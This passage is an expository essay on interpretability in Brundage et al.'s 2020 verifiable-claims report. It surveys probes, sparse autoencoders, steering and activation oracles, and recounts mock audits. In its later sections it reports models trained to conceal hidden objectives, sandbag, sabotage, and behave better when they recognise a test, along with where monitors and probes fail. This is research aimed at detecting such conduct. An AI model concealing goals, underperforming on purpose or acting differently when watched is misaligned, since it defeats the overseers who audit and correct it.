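# Interpretability as a means of verification in Brundage et al.'s 2020 report on verifiable claims

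## What the 2020 report says about interpretability

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) regularly claim that their systems are safe, for example, or that they keep users' data private. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed ten mechanisms that outsiders could use to check such claims. One is interpretability, or research into how and why a particular model produces its outputs. The authors expected this research to become a working tool for auditors, and they asked developers and funders to steer it toward that use.

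### Origins and purpose

The report was published in April 2020 with 59 authors. Miles Brundage, the lead author, then worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors came from universities, think tanks, non-profits and other companies, including Google and Intel. The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco, where 35 named participants discussed trust in AI development generally. While writing, the authors narrowed the subject to claims that somebody could check, partly because outside reviewers pressed them on scope.

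Specialists drafted the parts they knew, and the five corresponding authors led the editing. According to a note on the first page, the other listed authors do not necessarily endorse everything in the report. The pages on interpretability therefore don't necessarily reflect a consensus among all 59 authors, though the list includes Ruth Fong, Pang Wei Koh and Sara Hooker, whose interpretability research the report cites.

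Brundage and colleagues were worried that outsiders could not check AI developers' claims. By 2020 more than 80 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles for their work on AI. These principles are not binding, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company follows them. The report drew a comparison with air travel. Passengers board an aircraft because laws, institutions and technical checks support the manufacturer's safety claims, not because its publicity praises safety.

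Their remedy starts from the *verifiable claim*, a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. A statement that a system approves loans at equal rates for men and women qualifies, but a promise to act in society's interests is too vague. The standard is deliberately lower than that of formal verification, in which engineers seek a mathematical proof that a technical claim is certainly true under stated assumptions. Brundage and colleagues deal mostly with claims that evidence can make more or less likely but never settle. They also concede that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, such as overall safety, which tend to matter more to the public.

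The report divides its ten mechanisms into institutions, software and hardware. The institutional mechanisms are third-party auditing, red team exercises in which people attack a system to find its flaws, bounties for reporting bias and safety faults, and the sharing of AI incidents. The software mechanisms are audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving machine learning. The hardware mechanisms are secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, and computing support for academia. Interpretability is a software mechanism because it concerns the properties of a specific system, not the incentives of the people who build it.

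### Models, access and audits

A model here is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern this calculation, until the outputs are good enough. The weights normally stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes an input, change each time. Nobody chooses the weights or activations by hand, and few of them have an obvious meaning to a human reader.

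Someone with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access means access to the model's internals, such as weights and activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical white-box investigator as the company that owns the model, and the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator or response team that arrives after an incident. Researchers disagree on what grey-box access is. That paper uses the term for access to a deployed system's logs and settings but not the model's internals, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a limited view of the internals.

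Brundage and colleagues mostly have in mind a second, looser sense of "black box", which is a system whose behaviour people find hard to understand or anticipate. A developer has access to every weight of its own model and may still be unable to explain why the model turned down a loan application. Anyone who wants to check a claim by examining a model's internals therefore needs a method of explanation as well as access, and better methods do not give outsiders that access.

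An audit is a structured process in which somebody assesses whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with principles, regulations or norms. In an external or third-party audit, the auditor is independent of the organisation. A risk assessment is an estimate of the harm a system could cause, and the developer often makes it. Auditors and risk assessors need different things from interpretability, because an auditor can start from an existing claim and look for evidence for or against it, while a risk assessor also has to look for harms that nobody has yet described.

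### The case for interpretability

Brundage and colleagues begin by noting that claims about a system are hard to verify when it gives predictions without explanations or any view of its inner workings. They add that researchers had not agreed on what interpretability means, and they do not impose a technical definition because what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. A regulator or developer may want to know how a model behaves across all the inputs it could receive, while a layperson may only want to know why it made one prediction in their own case. Some researchers use "interpretability" only for the first kind of question and "explainability" only for the second.

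Not every system needs to be interpretable. The authors consider interpretability more important in sensitive domains such as healthcare and autonomous driving, where a wrong prediction can hurt someone, and in cases such as bank loans, where a rejected applicant needs to know what to change. They consider it less important where a model has performed well for long enough, or where making it more interpretable would compromise something else of value, such as privacy.

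The authors expect that, in the longer term, interpretability will be a key component of audits in domains where a system could harm people's rights or welfare. They also expect that certain uses of AI will not go ahead until auditors have an adequate "intuition" about how the model behaves. They note that regulated areas of finance already worked this way, and mention a New York investigation, still open at the time, into apparent gender discrimination in Apple Card credit limits. Intuition would then be a condition of deployment for those uses, but the authors do not explain how anyone would decide that an auditor has enough of it.

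An appendix surveys the methods available in 2020. Some explain a single prediction, for instance with a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most or a list of the training examples that most influenced the result. Others try to describe a model's behaviour as a whole, by approximating it with something simpler, such as a shallow decision tree, or by working out what its internal components contribute. The appendix also covers models designed to be readable by people, and interactive tools for exploring a model's errors. The authors acknowledge that most of these tools suited machine learning researchers best and that the published code rarely came with standard benchmarks for comparing methods. An auditor in 2020 would therefore have had little guidance on which methods to trust.

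The appendix illustrates what an explanation can do with the example of a model that recognises a wolf by the snow behind it. The example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), for which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built such a model on purpose. They trained a simple image classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

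Their method of explanation, called LIME, divides a photograph into patches, blanks out random sets of them, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple model *g* to these results by minimising L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the original model. L measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the altered pictures, π gives more weight to pictures close to the original, and Ω penalises complexity. For images, *g* is a weighted sum over a small number of patches, and the explanation is the patches that count most towards the answer. The procedure needs only black-box access.

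Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

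The eight correct answers matter most to an auditor, because the explanations show that the classifier reached them for a bad reason, which accuracy alone would not reveal. The explanations also help the auditor predict failures, since a model that relies on snow will probably fail on other animals in snow. The experiment is limited evidence, because the flaw was planted and crude, nearly half the students had already suspected it, and no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. A second look may therefore account for part of the change. LIME also describes the model only in the neighbourhood of the input it explains, so the viewer has to infer from one picture how the model will treat future ones.

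Another result from the same work suggests that a good record may not be enough to stand in for interpretability. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out messages from the same newsgroups but 57.3% on a fresh set of websites, because it had learned incidental words from the message headers. Removing many of those words lowered the score on the original test to 88.6% and raised the score on the websites to 69.0%. Past performance is good evidence only when new cases resemble the old ones, and an auditor may need an explanation of the model to judge whether they do.

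### The recommendation and its gaps

In recommendation 6, Brundage and colleagues call on AI developers and research funding bodies to support interpretability work "with a focus on supporting risk assessment and auditing". This focus is the main point of the recommendation, because interpretability research was already growing and much of it served other ends, such as helping engineers improve their models.

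They regarded heatmaps and similar methods for computer vision as among the best-developed parts of the field, and listed three directions that needed more attention:

- agreement on the criteria, objectives and frameworks of interpretability research;
- study of a model's provenance, meaning how its training data, its type and the way it learned made it what it is, instead of treating the finished model as given;
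- models constrained to be interpretable from the start, in place of attempts to explain them afterwards.

The snow classifier shows why provenance could matter to an auditor, because anyone who looked through its 20 training photographs could have spotted the fault without an explanation of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that interpretable design can reduce flexibility, accuracy or efficiency in some domains, and that a model with five or ten readable features is of little use for text. Brundage et al. called their list of directions incomplete and were unsure which would prove useful.

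Brundage and colleagues also warn researchers not to use interpretability techniques to offer clear explanations where clarity is not feasible, because a misleading explanation can produce unwarranted trust. In the husky experiment, a heatmap that wrongly highlighted the animals' ears and muzzles might well have made the students trust the bad classifier more, rather than less. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask that an explanation be faithful to the model as well as useful to the person reading it. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a summary and update of the report published in *Science*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) explicitly named AI developers as a possible source of misleading explanations. They also asked for tests of whether an explanation meets agreed standards, which the 2020 list had not mentioned.

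Recommendation 6 calls for research but sets no budget, target or date. Other recommendations in the report are easier to check. Under one, at least one AI laboratory would estimate the computing power behind a single project in great detail. Under another, governments would substantially increase funding for academic computing. A developer that pays for any interpretability research could say it has followed recommendation 6, and nobody could easily show otherwise. By the report's own definition, that is a poor verifiable claim. When OpenAI announced the report, it said it planned to adopt "several of these mechanisms" but did not name them. A numerical target for interpretability research would have been hard to write, however, because the field had not agreed on its aims.

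The recommendation also doesn't specify who should have access to which models. The report's section on third-party auditing partly addresses this by saying that auditors can receive privileged and secured access to a developer's private information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) later made such access part of its definition of an audit. But the 2020 report's list of things an auditor might examine covers privacy protection, testing, and the sources of data and labour, and does not include weights or activations. The section recommends that a task force research how to conduct and fund audits.

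In its discussion of privacy-preserving machine learning, the report says that encrypted computation, which lets people run a model without seeing it in readable form, could allow developers to share sensitive models with auditors more securely. This requires extra computation and communication. Encryption that hides a model's numbers from the auditor may also hide the activations that an interpretability method has to read, a difficulty the report does not discuss. When arguing for more academic computing power, the report observes that outsiders can test a system remotely as a black box but might find more problems with a copy of their own. It does not propose requiring any developer to provide one.

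## When an explanation of a model counts as evidence

Brundage and colleagues ask that an explanation give its user enough insight into the model and be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model does. By 2020 researchers had mostly tested insight by surveying people, but a survey can't establish faithfulness, because people may find a wrong explanation clear. An auditor needs faithfulness first, because an explanation of a process the model doesn't follow is not evidence about the model.

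### Testing faithfulness without a known answer

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has the true answer to compare an explanation with. Brundage and colleagues point out that anyone who could reliably anticipate a model's behaviour in all circumstances would not need an interpretability method. Researchers therefore have to test explanations indirectly.

One way to test an explanation method is to apply it where it ought to fail. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which the 2020 report cites, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers. This destroys whatever the classifier has learned, so a heatmap that explains its decisions should change completely. Some popular methods produced much the same heatmap anyway. They were largely tracing the edges of objects in the picture, which look like a plausible explanation whether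 or not the model uses them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) still lists skipping such checks among the field's common pitfalls. The check can discredit a method, but a pass shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way.

Researchers can also test a method by training a model to have a known secret or flaw and checking whether the method finds it. The result is easy to score, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Another test is to alter the part of the model that an explanation identifies and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

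### Probes, features, steering and descriptions

Most methods in the current debate about auditing read activations, so they need white-box access. The simplest is the linear probe, which tests whether activations carry information about one property, such as whether a response is deceptive. Researchers collect activations from responses they have already labelled, and write each set as a list of numbers *h*. The basic probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) then calculates

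P(deceptive | *h*) = σ(*w*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *w*ᵀ*h* is a weighted sum of the activations, *b* is a constant, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability. Training sets *w* and *b* to the values that best separate the labelled examples. The user then picks a threshold and flags every response that scores above it.

A probe that works on new examples shows that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanied deception in the training examples, such as a topic or tone, as the husky classifier learned to detect snow.

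A probe finds only what somebody has trained it to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explains the need for it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Most individual neurons in a language model respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, because the model stores more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing by rewriting the activations as

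*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each *f* measures how active that feature is on the current input. There are many features, but nearly all the *f*s are zero for any given input. In the standard version, training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λΣ|*fᵢ*|, where *ĥ* is the reconstruction on the right-hand side above. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. People or another AI model then label each feature from the inputs that activate it.

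Extracting a model's features can reveal concepts that nobody thought to search for, so it suits a risk assessor better than a probe does. But the labels are less reliable. Lan and colleagues warn that a feature labelled with a concept may stay inactive on some instances of it because a more specific feature has absorbed them. An inactive feature is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Coverage is also incomplete. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

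Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, researchers replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where *v* is a direction associated with a concept and α sets the strength of the push. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder, or from the average difference in activations between two contrasting sets of texts. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such an experiment gives causal evidence that a probe lacks, since the push changed the behaviour. It does not establish that the model relies on the same direction when nobody interferes, and a strong push can produce activations that never occur in normal use. Auditors have an obvious use for steering where they suspect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested.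 They can suppress the relevant direction and see whether the model behaves worse.

The newest tools describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. They insert the activations into the oracle's prompt in place of dummy words and add a question in English. The training questions have known answers, such as which words came just before or after the text that produced the activations. The researchers then test the oracle on different tasks, such as recovering a secret word from a model trained to hide it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking such an oracle "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" with the two options in both orders, because the order can sway the answer.

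A related tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses two models. One turns the activations *h* into a written description, and the other estimates *h* from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of *h*, but as *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes, nothing in that objective explicitly rewards faithfulness, so a description could in principle allow accurate reconstruction and still mislead a human reader.

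Descriptions do best on insight, since anyone can read them, but their faithfulness is the hardest to judge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether the information in them really comes from the activations. It finds that a describer may need training on the same data as the model it inspects, which is demanding for an outside auditor. Oracles also don't indicate how sure they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating confidence, using four oracles and the secret-word task. The most reliable was to have the oracle score each possible answer directly. This works only if the auditor can list the possible answers beforehand, which a risk assessor looking for an unknown harm can't do.

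### Claims of presence and claims of absence

Showing that a model has a property is much easier than showing that it lacks one. A single clear case of deception proves that a model can deceive. A claim that a model has no hidden objective rests on a search that found none, and that search is evidence only to the extent that it would have found a hidden objective if there were one.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, apply this to tests of behaviour. A model that hides a property whenever it is being tested produces the same record as a model that never had the property. In terms of probability,

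odds after testing = odds before × P(record | hidden) / P(record | absent)

If the two models are equally likely to produce the record, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, however many tests the evaluators run. Seth and Sankarapu limit the argument to grave claims that a model lacks something, such as hidden objectives or strategic deception. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present or to bound bias.

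The 2020 report had already cited a small version of the problem. In *How can we fool LIME and SHAP?* (2019), Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones that LIME generates, so LIME's explanations did not reveal the bias.

The argument holds fully only for a model that recognises every test and never fails to conceal its objectives. If concealment is imperfect, the fraction falls below 1 and good tests provide some evidence. Seth and Sankarapu allow for this, and would revise their position if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

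Inspecting a model's internals does not settle the matter either. A model with a hidden objective must differ somewhere in its weights from one without, so a good enough method could tell them apart, but any particular tool may miss the difference. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an oracle may fail to report a concept that is present in the activations, even when a probe can detect it. Seth and Sankarapu concede that mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal mechanisms, is "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own".

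They propose a pilot in which a developer would back a claim with three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and activation patching, in which researchers swap activations between inputs to find the components a behaviour depends on. They acknowledge that this might only replace weak behavioural assurance with more technical assurance that is also weak. They answer that agreement between independent methods is harder to get by accident or by gaming, and that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. However, their sample claim is that a model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. Refusal is observable behaviour, so a successful pilot would not show that the same kinds of evidence can rule out a hidden objective.

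### What a probe's error rates imply

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 responses, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 responses the probe flags, 95 are deceptive, or about 8.7%. The share is this low because honest responses are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the deceptive ones. Of the 98,906 unflagged responses, 5 are deceptive, or about 1 in 20,000, which is about a twentieth of the rate among all responses. A flag is therefore poor grounds for accusing a model over any single response, but it is useful for deciding which responses people should read.

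Both figures depend on the error rates holding for the model under audit. If the probe caught only 50% of that model's deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 5% of its honest ones, the auditor would learn very little from it, because 1% of flagged responses would be deceptive, as would about 1 in 1,900 unflagged responses.

The rates in the example are realistic for a good published result. Seth and Sankarapu report that linear probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The figures come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They set the 1% rate on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, so honest answers to questions that invite deception might well set off more false alarms.

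Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) give further reason for caution in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They found that deception probes fail even in straightforward cases, with false alarms on honest responses. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one. A single all-purpose probe raised AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain comes from choosing probes after seeing the results, though tests on synthetic data suggest that an auditor who knows the type of deception in advance could do about as well. The choice of training prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance.

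An auditor would ideally measure the error rates on the audited model itself. That requires responses from the model that are correctly labelled as deceptive or honest, and the auditor lacks such labels for spontaneous deception. Telling the model to lie produces labelled examples, but the model's activations may differ between instructed and unprompted lies.

### What became of the three research directions

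The first direction in the 2020 report was agreement on criteria and frameworks, and researchers have made proposals but have not agreed. Lan and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the field still had no standard system for auditing its own experiments. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that explained the same mechanism in a neural network in contradictory ways. A third paper later found that both were partly right but couldn't be compared because their methods differed. An auditor who had read only one of the first two would have had no reason to doubt it. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn them into guidelines. They deliberately don't offer a finished standard.

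*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., November 2026) is a survey that proposes a single framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims in mechanistic interpretability. It still lists evaluation and benchmarking among the open problems. Sara Hooker and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2020 report, are also coauthors of the survey.

There has been more technical progress on provenance. Barez and colleagues devote a chapter to methods that trace behaviour to training data. One tool, OLMoTrace, searches the training data for passages that match a model's output word for word. Other methods estimate how a model's weights, and therefore its answers, would have changed if a given example had counted for more or less in training. These estimates take a lot of computation and memory for large models. An auditor would also need access to the training data or records of the training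 run, which is different from having a copy of the finished weights.

Researchers also continue to work on models built to be interpretable. In weight-sparse training, for example, they force most of a model's weights to zero, so that each component connects to only a few others and the connections are easier to follow. But the survey covers such work only briefly and mostly concerns methods for explaining models after training. All three kinds of evidence in Seth and Sankarapu's pilot likewise apply to models built in the usual way. The field has mostly kept to the approach that Brundage and colleagues called the standard setting.

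### How much to expect of interpretability

Researchers also disagree about how far these methods can go. In April 2025 Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI, a check with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He was willing to "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and announced that Anthropic aimed for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He cited the growing number of features researchers could identify, early success in tracing a model's intermediate steps, and an exercise in which teams found a planted flaw, some of them with interpretability tools. A scan that good would support claims that a model doesn't have a particular problem, because the scan would probably have found the problem if it existed.

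Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that fully understanding models is the way to get results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. They now choose a measurable task connected to safety, try simple methods such as prompting, probing or steering first, and design something more complex only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk given at the same time, Nanda cited Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness, where simple steering had worked better than more elaborate techniques. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had become "a big convert to probes" and wanted a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

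Much of the case for this view comes from results with sparse autoencoders. Seth and Sankarapu cite several papers in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and one in which they did worse than random baselines. Better performance from probes is to be expected when the auditor already knows what to look for, because a probe learns directly from labelled examples of the target, while a sparse autoencoder learns only to reconstruct activations. The comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders when the task is to discover an unexpected property, because nobody could have trained a probe for it.

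By late 2026 Anthropic's researchers had moved towards Nanda's position in practice. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the outputs may miss more problems. Another was the need to investigate real cases of misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems.

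In his 2025 essay, Amodei warned that AI might advance too quickly for interpretability to mature in time. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him in September: "We need to slow down". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), Brittney Ball described his essay from the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as a reversal of his earlier opposition to a pause.

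## How interpretability has performed in audits and risk assessments

In a mock audit, organisers plant a flaw in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Because the organisers know the flaw, they can check whether the investigators' conclusions are right. Unlike tests of a single tool, a mock audit also tests whether investigators can notice the relevant evidence among everything else the tool produces and draw the right conclusion from it.

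### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known mock audit, which Amodei cited in 2025 as a reason for optimism. The researchers invented 52 errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and taught a language model about them through fabricated documents. According to these documents, for example, reward models favour answers that recommend films or give numbers with needless decimal places. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other 5, which it had not been trained to exploit, so it seems to have learned a general objective of getting high scores from the reward model rather than 47 separate habits.

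Four teams investigated. The three with access to the model and its training data found the hidden objective, and the one with only black-box access did not.

This result does not isolate the value of interpretability, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the model's internals. The winning teams found training documents that revealed the objective. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but a simple text search could have replaced it. Marks and colleagues reply that other uses of the sparse autoencoder beat the text search, so the tool may still have been useful. Auditors of a commercial model can't expect its training data to describe the flaw in plain English, so a text search would be much less useful to them.

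Whether black-box methods fail also depends on how thoroughly the organisers train the model to conceal its objective. In the original game, prompting the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of samples, and prompting it to continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from an openly available one, and both methods revealed almost nothing when used on the rebuilt model.

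They then tried a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents, unlike the one in the original game. One feature was active both when the model exploited several kinds of errors and when it read the documents. This is promising because auditors will often have to use a general-purpose tool. But the researchers already knew the objective when they recognised the feature as important, and in the original model it is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. They did not run a mock audit, and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know the objective.

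### AuditBench

A game with four teams is too small to compare many tools, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or flattery of every user. The researchers trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives four versions of each behaviour.

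The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. This tool uses a second AI model to write many varied openings, has the audited model continue them as plain text outside the chat format, and returns all the results to the agent. The two next-best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, were also black-box and used a second model in this way.

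The five white-box tools helped on only one of the four groups of models, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points higher |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Within 1 point of chat alone |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
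| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

The average across all four groups is close to zero, but the tools differed widely. Steering the model towards honesty cut overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%, which implies that the other four white-box tools raised it by about 3 points on average. Activation oracles and another form of steering did best, and each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models.

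A tool can find the right evidence without improving the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. First, the agent may not use the tool, as happened in two-thirds of the runs that offered a simple text-completion tool. Second, the tool's output can be noisy. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. Third, the agent had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. For this model, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

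The same tool, a sparse autoencoder, could help when the agent followed up well. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. It did better still with activation oracles, succeeding 14 times, and with two of the black-box tools, succeeding 15 times with each.

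These results are a reason not to assume that access to a model's internals will improve an audit, but they don't set a limit on what interpretability can do. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap. They also note that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model, which is one reason planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find.

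The scoring was also generous, because the agent could make ten guesses in each run and succeeded if any was right. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that had none.

### False alarms and open sabotage

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which false accusations were the main problem. One team prepared five models, and another tried to tell which were sandbagging, or performing below their real ability in tests. Two of the five were sandbagging. In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could study transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes. They identified one sandbagging model but missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.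 They therefore classified one model correctly, compared with the three they would have got right by labelling all five harmless.

The probes did better than this score suggests. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many of the test tasks, which the black-box methods had failed to do. But internal readings can be wrong, as behavioural tests can, and the probes also raised false alarms on harmless models. The investigators could not easily validate or interpret the probes' scores, so they relied too much on the transcripts.

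In a second phase, the investigators could also train the models on a few correct answers to see whether performance jumped. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but it also improved some harmless models, and the final score was two out of five. In its summary of the game, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute still judged white-box methods significantly more promising than black-box ones, but called probes and sparse autoencoders fragile. The evidence for sparse autoencoders is weaker because the researchers tried them only after they knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues also caution that one team of investigators and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate error rates.

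Interpretability played no reported part in the most successful of these mock audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent tested the five models in about 2,100 conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs, and the auditor caught the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

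The saboteurs sometimes deleted data openly or stated their aim in their written reasoning, since nobody had trained them to hide it. Behavioural testing is enough for an audit of this kind. The result has little bearing on a model that conceals its aims, the case where Seth and Sankarapu consider internal evidence necessary. Treutlein and colleagues note that a model that can recognise an audit might behave well until it ends.

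### Evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Measuring that kind of recognition has become one of the main uses of interpretability on real models. Anthropic reported such measurements for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's April 2026 system card, a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks. The company ran the model through automated audits made up of invented scenarios. It then used an activation verbalizer, a tool closely related to the activation oracle, to describe in words the model's activations from just before each reply.

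After removing scenarios that mentioned testing, Anthropic found some form of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs of it in another 9.4%. In most of the turns with clear awareness, the model's outputs did not mention it. In one scenario, the model refused to help buy enriched uranium and reasoned only about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

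The verbalizer can invent details, so these percentages need a comparison. Anthropic applied the same method to 465 real coding sessions and found unspoken awareness in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. This suggests that the method rarely raises false alarms in ordinary coding, but Anthropic accepts that they could be more common in high-stakes conversations. A separate probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

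To find out whether this awareness affected the results, Anthropic took an earlier version of the model and suppressed directions in its activations linked to being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse it. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Suppressing unrelated directions had smaller or insignificant effects, so the change probably did not come just from altering the activations. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did with their activations unaltered.

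Judging from this experiment, the ordinary audits probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was, mostly with regard to misuse. The size of the error is less certain. Anthropic kept the suppression weak enough to avoid garbled outputs, so it may not have removed all of the awareness, and it ran the experiment on an earlier version of the model.

### Investigating misbehaviour

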